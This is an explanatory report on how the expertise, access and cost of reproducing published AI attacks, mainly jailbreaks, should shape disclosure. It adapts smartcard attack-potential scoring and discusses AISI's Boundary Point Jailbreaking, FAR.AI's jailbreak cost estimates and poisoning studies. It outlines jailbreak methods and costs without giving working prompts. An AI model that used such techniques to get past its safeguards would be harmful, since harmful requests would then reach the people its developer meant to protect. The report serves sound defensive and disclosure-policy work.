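# How the expertise needed to reproduce published attacks on AI systems affects disclosure decisions

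## What it means to reproduce an attack, and why the answer affects disclosure

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make the system do something its developer or operator meant to prevent, such as answering a forbidden question or leaking private data. University researchers, company testers, hobbyists and criminals all look for such attacks, and many of them publish what they find as an outline, a full paper, or working code that anyone can download. How many other people can then reproduce the attack depends on the skill, access and money required, and whoever found the attack has to estimate this before deciding what to publish.

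Suppose a researcher finds a prompt that gets a popular chatbot to answer almost any harmful question. She can keep quiet, which leaves the flaw open until someone else finds it, or report it privately to the developer. She can also publish a paper on how often the safeguards failed, with or without the prompt. If any reader can copy the prompt and use it at once, publishing it gives every reader a working attack. Leaving it out is safer only if readers can't rebuild it from the paper's outline in an afternoon. If the prompt needs so much adjustment that only a few specialists could make it work, leaving it out hampers other researchers and stops few attackers.

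### The main kinds of attack

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by criteria that include the attacker's goal and what the attacker must control. Most of the attacks it lists fall into five kinds.

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. Universal jailbreaks are the most valuable kind to an attacker because they work on many different harmful requests without being rewritten for each. Publication practices vary widely. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe in *FLARE-AI*, a proposal for a common reporting system, that people post many jailbreaks on social media, sometimes irresponsibly. Academic papers more often give a method, a success rate and a few examples.

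An adversarial example is an input, often an image, altered to make a model misclassify it, but so slightly that a person may not notice. The attacker chooses the error, such as making a car's vision system read a stop sign as a speed limit. Researchers usually publish the algorithm and its results on standard test images, often with code. Lohn and Hoffman (2022), in *Securing AI*, judged that proofs of concept for attacks on machine learning (code or a prompt that shows an attack working) were less dangerous to release than their software counterparts, because they tended to fail outside the laboratory. For example, a pattern painted on a missile launcher to hide it from image recognition fails if a single frame from the wrong angle reveals the launcher. That was a reasonable view of image attacks in 2022, but it applies poorly to jailbreaks, which researchers generally demonstrate on the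 same product that an attacker would use.

Prompt injection places instructions where an AI system will treat them as legitimate, for example in a web page it reads for a user. When the instructions arrive in outside material, the victim is usually the user. The attacker may obtain the user's private data or take control of an agent, an AI system that acts through software tools. Publications typically demonstrate the attack on a particular product or design.

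Extraction attacks use a model's answers to recover information its owner wants to keep private, either passages of the training data or facts about the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training). NIST cites results in which researchers extracted email addresses at rates above 8% from certain models, and others in which they worked out undisclosed internal dimensions of commercial models using only queries. Papers normally report the method and the recovery rate but withhold the personal data.

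In a poisoning attack, an attacker plants material in a model's training data so that the finished model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose, sometimes only when a trigger phrase appears. The attacker can then secretly influence a system that other people build and trust. Most public work on poisoning is experimental and examines how much planted data an attacker needs. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and the developer Anthropic ran what the institute describes as the largest study so far of such hidden triggers.

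It is debatable whether all of these count as vulnerabilities in the software sense. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) adopts the software definition, roughly a condition that lets someone break a stated or implied security policy. It then points out that this definition sorts cases poorly, since a person who wears sunglasses to confuse a face recognition system is also altering an input so that a model errs. The label matters in practice because a company that does not regard a jailbreak as a vulnerability may not handle it under its vulnerability procedures.

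### Discovery cost and reproduction cost

Finding an attack for the first time takes skill, time and money. Reproducing it means making it work again from what its finder has published, which can be much easier or much harder than finding it. For example, experts may spend weeks finding a prompt that a stranger can paste in seconds. But an algorithm that fits on one page may still take a good engineer weeks to get running. The skill barrier is the part of the reproduction effort that requires expertise nobody can simply buy or download.

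Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, give the clearest account of why the gap matters. They were writing about AI research that someone might misuse, a broader class than attacks on AI systems, but their reasoning applies here too. Publication doesn't help attackers who would have made the discovery anyway, or people who cannot understand or apply what they read. It helps those in between, in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. This zone includes very capable attackers if only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made the discovery, and it extends to novices if the publication includes a tool that runs at the press of a button.

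How hard an attack is to reproduce therefore depends on what its finder releases. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, the scientific idea most helps capable readers who had nearly reached it themselves, while code most helps less capable readers, because an expert could have written it from the paper. In the invented case, the researcher's outline and her prompt would help different people.

The difficulty of reproducing an attack can be easy to underestimate or overestimate, and the way to find out is to try. When OpenAI held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, two master's students at Brown University rebuilt and published a version of it to show that withholding was futile. Their success showed that two trained students could do the work, but not how many would-be propagandists could have done the same. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against reasoning only from the most capable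 attackers.

Some measurements now exist for jailbreaks, mostly of the effort needed to discover them. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart differed by a factor of 40 for certain kinds of request. The time to find a universal jailbreak had gone from minutes to several hours, but every system the institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, according to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In spring 2026 the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of the newest ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Six hours is not long, but the team was practised and had its own software.

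*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates the dollar cost of finding jailbreaks by combining mostly public techniques. The researchers, at FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, assembled 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and had software combine them at random into 1,000 candidate attacks. They counted a candidate as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five areas, four involving weapons and one involving hacking. In July 2026 the random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5, at an average of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at an average of about $278 each. It found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

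One experienced red-teamer, a tester who plays the attacker, then put together 500 candidates by hand from the same techniques. Of these, 385 (77%) were universal against Grok and 231 (46%) against Gemini, compared with about 6% and 2% of the random candidates. The expert's successes fell in the same areas as the random ones, so on these two models experience mostly reduced the number of attempts needed for a search that random trial would have completed anyway. The expert also found nothing against the other two models, although the test left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

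The dollar figures assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which consists largely of other people's published ideas. Much of the apparently low cost of discovering an attack is therefore the cost of recombining earlier publications. Timm and colleagues also expected prompts copied word for word to work less well, because developers block exact attacks that circulate widely, so they rebuilt each idea in a new form. Reproducing an attack by pasting a prompt thus takes seconds only at first. Once the developer has reacted, a would-be user must adapt the idea, which again requires skill.

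### Skill at attacking models and skill in the field where harm is done

"Expertise" covers both skill at attacking models and skill in the domain of the harm, such as biology or network intrusion. The first means knowing how safeguards fail and how to get past them. One person rarely has both. The researcher in the example may be excellent at attacking models but unable to tell whether the chatbot's answer to a question about a pathogen is correct.

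The FAR.AI test shows what an assessment can establish with attack skill alone. Red-teamers with no specialist training in the weapons fields checked a sample of 600 attempts by hand. They counted an answer as a success if it was on topic, actionable and, for technical requests, specific enough that a specialist could in principle judge its accuracy, but nobody then did so. The totals therefore measure how often a model complied. They don't measure uplift, which is how much the answers would help an attacker do things they otherwise could not do, or could do only more slowly. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, propose an independent body that would receive jailbreak reports and, for this reason, call in outside specialists to check the outputs.

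Publishing a jailbreak makes it easier to get past a model's safeguards but leaves the expertise needed to use the model's answers roughly unchanged. A trained biologist with bad intentions may lack only the jailbreak, which they can now copy. A novice with the same prompt still has to carry out the instructions, notice mistakes and correct them. A capable model can supply some of the knowledge the novice lacks, so how much protection this gives depends partly on the model. By the end of 2025 the AI Security Institute rated current systems as up to 90% better than human experts at helping to troubleshoot laboratory experiments. Jailbreaking skill can also spread. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the armed group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking.

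For some attacks, the second kind of expertise hardly matters. Someone who uses prompt injection to steal someone's email needs no further knowledge to profit from it, so almost the only expertise required is the skill to carry out the attack.

### Coordinated disclosure

People argued about whether to publish security weaknesses long before computers existed. *Is it harmful to discuss security vulnerabilities?*, by the computer scientist Blaze, reprints a passage from an 1853 book by the lockmaker A. C. Hobbs. Hobbs thought it was a fallacy that discussing bad locks openly taught dishonesty, because "Rogues are very keen in their profession" and already knew more than locksmiths could teach them. A century later, readers of a manual on opening safes were urged to destroy the book once they had learned its contents. Hobbs's argument depends on burglars having already done the work of finding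 the weaknesses. If they have, secrecy keeps only the locks' owners uninformed.

The same argument developed faster in software. The security specialist Schneier (2001), in *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, recalls that people who found flaws in the early years told the vendor quietly. From 1988 they could also tell CERT, a clearing house that verified reports, alerted vendors and published the flaws once a fix existed. With no publicity before the fix, vendors had little reason to hurry, and many flaws stayed open for years. The full disclosure movement grew out of frustration with these delays. Its best-known outlet was Bugtraq, a mailing list that began in 1993 as an open forum for "no-holds-barred discussion" of vulnerabilities (USENIX, 1999). Publicity forced vendors to act, but it also gave attackers material. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy"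 and listed malicious programs, such as Code Red and Nimda, that had followed public demonstrations of the flaws they used.

Schneier supported disclosing flaws in full detail because vendors dismissed vague reports as theoretical. But he thought it irresponsible to distribute automatic attack tools, which he argued let anyone exploit a flaw, whatever their skill. He also opposed publishing flaws in critical systems that nobody could easily fix, and he favoured giving vendors a few weeks' notice. CERT allowed 45 days at the time.

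Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the finder tells the affected developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the clearing house set up in 1988, describes the roles involved. The finder discovers the flaw, the vendor makes or maintains the product, and a coordinator may step in between them, especially when a flaw affects several vendors. The embargo is the agreed period during which everyone involved keeps the flaw from the public. An embargo is more likely to leak the longer it lasts and the more parties it includes. CERT/CC also reminds participants that what one person can find, another can too, which is an argument for a short embargo when a flaw is easy to find.

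British agencies have backed extending coordinated disclosure to AI safeguards, as Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* describes. The practice does not suit AI perfectly, because it assumes a fix will be ready when the wait ends, and Musser and colleagues note that repairing a model may require expensive retraining or may not be feasible. Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic and argue that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. Both views can be true if "fix" means blocking a particular attack while the underlying weakness remains. This reading is consistent with FAR.AI's finding that rebuilt versions of old ideas still worked on two of the four models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave worry more that some developers' reporting programmes bind finders to secrecy with no end date, so a privately reported flaw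 may never become public.

The skill barrier alone does not determine whether to publish an attack. If the barrier is low, full release would let many people use the attack, which favours delay. But if the attack was also easy to discover, attackers may already have it, and delay mainly keeps users uninformed. A high barrier makes publication safer only while it lasts, and a single released tool can remove it. The finder, and anyone who reviews the finder's choice, has to judge when a high or low skill barrier justifies publishing an attack, delaying it or withholding it.

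## Listing the skill, access and money an attack requires

An attack can be hard to repeat for several reasons, and publication removes only some of them. A finder who sums up the difficulty in one word can therefore easily get it wrong, so listing separately what a second person would need is safer. For an attack on an AI system, the list covers expertise, elapsed time, knowledge of the target, the kind of access, the number of queries, computing cost, and accounts that keep working after the developer has flagged suspicious requests.

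### The parts of a reproduction cost

Expertise and time can substitute for each other, since a practised tester may do in an afternoon what takes a beginner weeks. Knowledge of the target means facts about the system that the developer has not made public, such as whether a safeguard classifier (a separate model that blocks harmful material) checks the user's requests, the model's answers or both.

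Attackers have roughly three levels of access. Someone who holds a model's weights (its parameters) can run it on their own machines. The AI Security Institute notes that they can also cheaply remove the model's trained refusals and switch off any classifiers, and that the developer cannot patch copies it no longer hosts. Some services return scores with each answer, such as how probable the model found each word, which an attacker can use to see whether a small change helped. Others return only an answer or a refusal. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says that closed models were hard to jailbreak because attackers could not see inside them, until the AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that needs only the system's responses.

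Each query takes time, costs money and may attract attention. Common Criteria's *CEM:2022* (2022), the evaluation manual of an international scheme for certifying secure products, gives the example of an attacker guessing a numeric passcode at a terminal that locks after repeated failures. In the worst case there are 5,026 possible codes and the attacker can try 60 an hour, so an average attack needs 2,513 guesses and takes about 42 hours. Without the lock, the same guesses would take far less time. A limit on how fast users can query a chatbot similarly slows an attack that depends on many attempts.

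Developers may also detect and ban malicious users. An attack that works the first time needs one account, but one that fails thousands of times before it succeeds produces thousands of suspicious requests, so the attacker needs accounts that stay active after being flagged or a supply of new ones.

Computing cost ranges from nothing, for a prompt typed into a free chatbot, to sums that only a large organisation can pay. Forkast reports that OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. A single GPU would take about 80 years to do this. A reader who copies a prompt found by such a search does not have to pay for the search.

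Common Criteria notes that these requirements can partly replace one another. Expertise or software can save time, and a freely distributed tool can let people with little expertise mount an attack that once needed experts. AI agents may now also supply some of the missing skill. An attack therefore rarely has a single set of requirements, and the relevant set for a disclosure decision is the least demanding one that a plausible attacker could put together.

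### How Common Criteria scores an attacker's effort

Common Criteria evaluators have long had to turn such a list into a number called attack potential, which measures the effort needed to exploit a flaw in a product. In the general method, they add up points for five factors: elapsed time (0 to 19), expertise (0 to 8), knowledge of the product (0 to 11), window of opportunity (0 to 10) and equipment (0 to 9). A total of 9 or less means an attacker with "basic" potential could succeed, and 25 or more means the attack is beyond even "high" potential.

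Expertise has four levels. A layman has no particular expertise and scores 0. A proficient person knows the security behavior of that type of product and scores 3. An expert also understands the underlying algorithms and the techniques for devising new attacks, and scores 6. Evaluators award 8 points for multiple experts only when separate steps of the attack need experts in strictly different fields, such as hardware manipulation and cryptography.

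The general method gives one total for finding an attack and carrying it out. The smartcard industry, which makes the chips in bank cards and passports, found this inadequate. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), shared guidance for European certification bodies, explains that people who rely on the certificates need to know the effort of demonstrating an attack separately from the effort of using it, for example "once a script is published on the Internet". Smartcard evaluators therefore rate every factor twice, first for identification, which means creating the attack and showing that it works, and then for exploitation, which means repeating it on another copy of the product with the instructions from the identification phase. These ratings correspond closely to discovery cost and reproduction cost.

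ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the European Union's version of this guidance, published in draft, sets these points:

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 |
| | Over four months (exceptional cases) | 6 | 10 |
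| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 |
| | Multiple experts | 7 | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public (open to anyone) | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted (shared under a confidentiality agreement) | 2 | 2 |
| | Sensitive (limited to particular teams) | 4 | 3 |
| | Critical (limited to teams that strictly need it) | 6 | 5 |
| | Critical+ (known to a few individuals) | 9 | Not practical |
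| Access to the product | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 samples | 1 | 2 |
| | Under 100 samples | 2 | 4 |
| | Over 100 samples | 3 | 6 |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 |
| | Specialised | 3 | 4 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 |
| | Multiple bespoke | 7 | 8 |
| Special test samples | Public or not required | 0 | Not applicable |
| | Restricted | 2 | Not applicable |
| | Sensitive | 5 | Not applicable |
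| | Critical | 9 | Not applicable |

Evaluators add the points in both columns. A product with a total of 15 or less gets no rating against that attack. A total of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with basic potential, 21 to 24 means enhanced-basic, 25 to 30 means moderate, and 31 or more means high. The product also rates high if any factor makes the attack impractical.

For smartcards, ENISA also defines expertise more precisely than the general method does. A proficient attacker can follow someone else's procedure if the instructions describe any adjustments in detail. Only an expert can implement a newly published attack from a paper. These definitions are useful for disclosure decisions because they imply that publishing a detailed procedure with the paper lets proficient attackers, as well as experts, reproduce the attack.

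Evaluators may still rate an attack as requiring an expert if its instructions are complete but very complex to carry out. If an attack has no exact instructions but differs only slightly from one that does, they may rate it as requiring only a proficient attacker. They must ignore any advantage from their own laboratory's unpublished procedures, because the rating should reflect the difficulty for people outside the laboratory.

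### A worked example

Two hypothetical attacks target a commercial chatbot that returns only answers and refusals. One is a jailbreak template, a block of text that a user pastes in front of a harmful question. An expert tester found it in seven hours. The other is an optimisation algorithm that searches for inputs that get past the safeguards. Its inventors spent about two months on it and published a paper without code. A capable reader would need about three weeks to get it running. The search uses up about 20 accounts.

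| Factor | Template: identification | Template: exploitation | Algorithm: identification | Algorithm: exploitation | Basis for the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 | 0 | 5 | 6 | Scheme's values; durations are the author's assumptions |
| Expertise | 5 (expert) | 0 (layman) | 5 (expert) | 4 (expert) | Scheme's definitions; applying them to prompts is the author's judgement |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Author's assumption that public information is enough |
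| Access | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Author's judgement, counting accounts as samples |
| Equipment | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | Scheme lists an ordinary computer as standard |
| Special test samples | 0 | Not applicable | 0 | Not applicable | Author's assumption that none are needed |
| Total | 7 | 2 | 12 | 14 | |

The template scores a total of 9, so the chatbot would get no rating against it. The algorithm scores 26, and a product would resist attackers of moderate potential if that were the lowest score of any successful attack on it.

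The totals in a column are comparable between attacks, and by that measure the algorithm (14 exploitation points) is far harder to repeat than the template (2). The algorithm's score doesn't mean that repeating it is harder than inventing it, because a month's work earns more points in one column than in the other.

Suppose the inventors then release working code. A proficient user might now get the algorithm running within a day, which cuts time from 6 points to 3 and expertise from 4 to 2. The exploitation score falls to 9 and the total to 21, the lowest score in the enhanced-basic band.

 

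The template's score can also rise if the developer blocks its exact wording, because a user then has to adapt it. If a small change is enough, the scheme's borderline rule suggests rating the attacker as proficient, and the work might take a few hours. Together, the added skill and time raise the exploitation score from 2 points to 7 and the total to 14, which is still too low for a rating.

One rule for smartcards would lower the template's score further. If an attacker extracts a secret master key that every card shares, evaluators award no exploitation points, because the instructions passed to the next attacker already contain the key. A universal jailbreak that anyone can paste arguably fits this rule. If it does, which is again the author's judgement, the template would score 0 for exploitation and 7 in total.

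### Where a smartcard scheme fits AI badly

Adding the two columns makes sense for a certifier, who wants to know whether anyone will mount the attack at all. For disclosure, the exploitation column should be considered separately, because the total can mislead someone deciding what to publish. Suppose several experts with critical inside knowledge, bespoke equipment and more than 100 accounts needed over four months to find one universal prompt. Identification alone would score 27, a moderate rating, even if any reader could then paste the prompt.

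For that column, evaluators also assume that the finder has released a full step-by-step script that the second attacker can use. ENISA calls this the worst case and doubts that it always holds, since rival criminal groups may not share their methods. AI researchers often publish less than a script, so the worked example uses a rating for the algorithm in the paper instead. A rater who follows the smartcard rule literally would score both attacks as if everything had been published, so the scores would not show the effect of withholding anything.

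Counting samples makes little sense for a hosted chatbot. Someone attacking a smartcard may destroy many cards, and the scheme sets a limit on how many are practical to obtain, based on how many the manufacturer made. For a run of 20,000 cards, the limit is 1,025 for identification and 248 for exploitation. A chatbot has no production run, and accounts are only a rough substitute for cards. The general method's window of opportunity is a closer fit because it also covers the attacker's need to stay undetected, which bans make difficult, as Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro explain in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*, a 2026 paper from Italy's cybersecurity agency.

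The equipment category also suits attacks on AI models poorly, because evaluators classify equipment mainly by purchase price. Equipment priced up to €10,000 is standard, up to €200,000 is specialised, and anything more expensive is bespoke. But attackers can rent computing by the hour. A large search might need hardware worth millions for only a day, so the hardware's purchase price is a poor guide to what the attacker paid.

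Smartcards also change slowly. The guidance suggests three to five years as a general limit on a useful attack, roughly the life of a generation of cards. A developer can change a hosted model's safeguards much faster. The guidance does allow for a shorter limit in one example, where an operator cancels a lost card within days, so an attack that takes a week to extract its key is not practical. An attack that takes three weeks to rebuild is of little use against a chatbot whose developer will block it in two, but it stays useful indefinitely against a model whose weights are public.

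The scheme does not count the expertise an attacker needs after the attack succeeds. A card's evaluation ends once the key is extracted, but someone who uses a jailbreak to get instructions for a pathogen still has to do the laboratory work. A rater could award points for multiple experts, one in jailbreaking and one in biology, but then the score would describe a particular misuse as well as the jailbreak. Attack potential also excludes the amount of damage that would follow. Malacario and colleagues note that evaluators assume the maximum impact in every case. Ranking consequences requires a severity score, such as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale.

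The scoring is a convention even for the products it was designed for. Common Criteria warns that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for each technology, and Malacario and colleagues repeat a criticism that the method is too generic and subjective. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation points without carrying out the full attack. In smartcard certification, the developer can challenge the estimates, and a certification body settles any dispute. There is no comparable procedure for checking the points a researcher assigns to a jailbreak. For AI, the list of factors and the practice of rating each one twice are more useful than the total score.

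### How long experts take to find jailbreaks

Most available measurements cover one item on the list, the hours an expert needs to find a jailbreak. The best-known figure is the AI Security Institute's 40-fold difference in expert time between two models, both tested with requests for help with biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public attack on the earlier model, but more than seven hours to develop a new universal jailbreak for the later one.

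The 10 minutes is therefore close to the time an expert needs to reproduce a known attack, while the seven hours is the time needed to discover a new one. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presented the whole increase as an improvement. That is reasonable as a description of the defences, since each figure is the time a skilled team took to get through them. It does not mean that inventing a jailbreak had become 40 times harder, because nobody had to invent one for the earlier model.

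The hours needed to jailbreak a model also depend heavily on the request and on the company that made the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the institute's work, Davies said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Recent models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours. Davies called hours a "pretty rough metric" and attributed improved resistance mainly to companies' deliberate investment in safeguards. The institute's data support this, showing almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack. A finder cannot assume that an attack on a newer model was harder to find.

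In 2026 the institute still usually took hours to jailbreak well-defended models, although its tests shifted towards hacking. That spring, its team spent six hours on ChatGPT and found a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. CNAS reports that the institute jailbroke Claude Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days. Before the launch of GPT-5.6, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's own account.

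These results seem to conflict with FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the two sets of tests differed in their targets, versions and criteria. A plausible explanation is that recombining published ideas is no longer enough to break the best-defended models, while a specialist team that develops new methods can still break them in hours or days. If so, finding an attack on those models requires a high level of skill, even though it takes little time.

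Developers use their own testers and also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders who report flaws. In January 2026, according to CNAS, Anthropic's newest defences went through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming and 198,000 attempts without anyone finding a universal jailbreak, although testers did find narrower ones. A result of zero gives only a lower limit on the effort needed to find one. If every hour had carried the same chance of success, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95% level, with an average of one universal jailbreak every 570 hours or so. In practice the chance varies, because one hour from a team with a new technique may be worth hundreds from testers trying familiar ones. Total hours are therefore hard to interpret unless the developer also reports who did the testing and with what tools.

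Repeating any of these attacks could take someone else more or less work than the reported hours suggest. The hours include failed attempts that a reader of the finished work can skip, but they usually leave out the months a specialist team spent earlier on building its software, which a reader may have to rebuild. They also don't show whether an attack still works after a fix. OpenAI reproduced and blocked the specific GPT-5.6 attacks before release, so the exact prompts might have failed for anyone else who tried them, but the institute expected further testing to find similar methods. A finder who reports "six hours to jailbreak" should say separately what a reader would need to repeat the attack.

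### What non-experts can do

There is much less evidence about beginners. In a user study presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2024, Yu and colleagues asked 92 people with varied experience to write jailbreaks by hand, and found that participants often succeeded regardless of how much they knew about language models. The models they attacked lacked the layers of classifiers that companies have since added, so the result may not hold for current systems. The study also tested writing new jailbreaks, which is harder than copying a published one.

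The AI Security Institute wrote that a novice would need "far longer" than its expert's seven hours to develop a similar attack on the best-defended models. This is a judgement by experienced testers, who did not time any novices. The institute also found that basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some recent systems, and that some systems answered certain malicious requests without any jailbreak. Attacking those systems takes almost no skill, so publishing one more jailbreak changes little.

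The institute has better data on whether novices can use a model's answers. It asked people without a scientific background to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, presumably 95%). Writing a protocol is easier than carrying it out, and the study did not involve copying a jailbreak. But the results suggest that when a jailbreak gives a novice access to a capable model's help, a rater who assumes the novice must supply all the biological expertise will overestimate the barrier.

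## Testing whether others can repeat the attack from the published account

People who have found an attack are poorly placed to judge how hard it is to repeat from their own description, because they know which steps matter and fill gaps in the draft without noticing. They may also want the attack to seem hard to repeat, since that makes publication easier to justify. They can get a more reliable estimate by giving the draft to capable people who did not build the attack and recording what those people achieve, how long it takes and how much help they need. This test is most useful before publication, when the finders can still remove a detail or ask for a longer embargo.

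Security researchers have run comparable tests on software flaws. *Understanding the Reproducibility of Crowd-reported Security Vulnerabilities* (2018) describes how a group of analysts spent 3,600 hours trying to reproduce 368 flaws that outsiders had reported, or almost ten hours per flaw. They found that the reports often lacked information and that reproducibility was low. Those reports were already public, but a finder could test a draft the same way.

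### How to run the test

The testers should resemble the people whose misuse of the attack would be a concern. For an attack on a chatbot, that could mean a few engineers who attack models for a living and a few good programmers who have never done so. They should receive exactly the material that would be published and be free to use anything else a reader could use, including AI agents. They need the developer's permission to attack its system, and test questions whose answers would be harmless if leaked.

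Before testing starts, the finder should set a time limit and define success, for example as useful answers to at least eight of ten unseen questions. Each tester then logs hours worked, money spent, queries sent and accounts lost. Testers should also log every question they ask the finder and every reply, because one hint can save a week of work. If a tester had help, a similar person working alone would probably need at least as long.

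If there are enough testers, half can work from the public draft and half from a fuller version containing the details the finder plans to withhold. The difference in how long the two groups take measures how much withholding those details slows people down. If both groups finish in about two days, withholding them achieves very little.

Small tests are much better at showing that an attack is easy to reproduce than that it is hard. One programmer who gets it working in an afternoon is enough to show that it is easy, but failures are weaker evidence that it is hard. If none of *n* independent testers succeeds, the highest success rate still compatible with that result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). That is 63% for three testers and 26% for ten, and it falls below 5% only after 59 failures. Even at a 5% success rate, if 50 similar people attempted the attack independently,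 the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 92%, and that person could share the code with the rest.

Few finders can recruit 59 engineers, and each additional tester might leak the draft. Notes on where testers got stuck are therefore usually more informative than the number who failed.

### How the AI Security Institute disclosed Boundary Point Jailbreaking

In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method for producing universal jailbreaks of chatbots protected by safeguard classifiers. The institute checked whether outsiders could repeat the attack and used the result to justify publishing.

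The institute's team had tested the method in November 2025 on two commercial systems, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. According to AISI's website announcement, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, developing a jailbreak took about $330 and 660,000 queries for Anthropic's system and about $210 and 800,000 queries for OpenAI's. The team graded the models' answers to unseen questions about biological misuse by checking for specific technical details. Average scores rose from 0% to 25.5% on Anthropic's system and to 75.6% on OpenAI's. Basic additional prompting raised the Anthropic figure to 68%.

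Almost anyone can afford the few hundred dollars this attack costs, but the expertise it requires might stop people from repeating it. The institute spent months on research and development. Human testers had earlier spent about 3,700 hours on a version of Anthropic's classifiers and found only one universal jailbreak.

The institute reported two separate pieces of evidence about how hard the attack was for others to repeat. According to the announcement, a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks even with the institute's help. The full paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026), adds that the team verified the difficulty by "observing experienced research engineers" who tried to implement the method from the public paper. The team concluded that reproducing a successful attack on a real system would take substantial further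 research and development.

| Who worked on the attack | What they had | Reported result | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute's team | Its own research | Working attacks after months of development | Total hours of work |
| A researcher at a leading company | The institute's assistance | Reproduction after several weeks | Hours worked and how much help |
| Experienced research engineers | The public paper | Substantial further development needed | Number of people, time spent and whether anyone succeeded |

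Davies and colleagues told both companies about the attack at least six weeks before publication. Both companies replicated it with the institute and developed measures against it. The published paper explains the central idea and includes an example found against a simple test classifier. The team withheld its code and the attack text that worked on the commercial systems. It also withheld some improvements to the method's efficiency and stability, and some of the prompting that drew fuller answers from the models.

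Davies and colleagues gave three reasons for publishing. First, the attack exploits basic properties of classifier-based defences, so no single patch would remove it, and developers well beyond the two companies needed to know. Second, the central idea was natural enough that sophisticated attackers were probably already exploring something similar. Third, the research suggested a practical defence: looking for suspicious patterns across many requests instead of assessing each exchange alone. They judged that the benefit of informing defenders outweighed the marginal risk of informing attackers.

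### How well the evidence supports that decision

Later work supports the claim that the attack would be hard to patch. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic ran the attack against the company's own classifiers. Depending on the model, 92–100% of their attempts with 25 harmful biology prompts got past the latest deployed version. They called the attack the strongest universal jailbreak then available against deployed safeguards. Their results show that the notice period had ended without a complete fix, but because the test scored each exchange separately, it does not show whether monitoring across requests would have caught the attacker.

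If nobody can fully patch an attack, delaying publication until there is a fix could mean waiting indefinitely. But publishing is also riskier, because each new person who masters the method has longer to use it. The skill barrier and the withheld details then have to provide the protection that a full patch would.

The claim that sophisticated attackers were already close is plausible, but the institute offered no direct evidence for it. It is also slightly at odds with the months of development and the weeks of assisted reproduction. Both could be true if the idea is easy to think of but the engineering is hard. In that case, the readers whom publication helps most, Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", are people who could do several weeks of difficult research but had not thought of this approach. Nobody has published an estimate of how many there are.

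The defensive benefit is the most persuasive of the three reasons. The institute could have recommended monitoring across requests without describing the attack, but then developers it had not contacted could not have tested their own systems against the attack and would have had to take the recommendation on trust.

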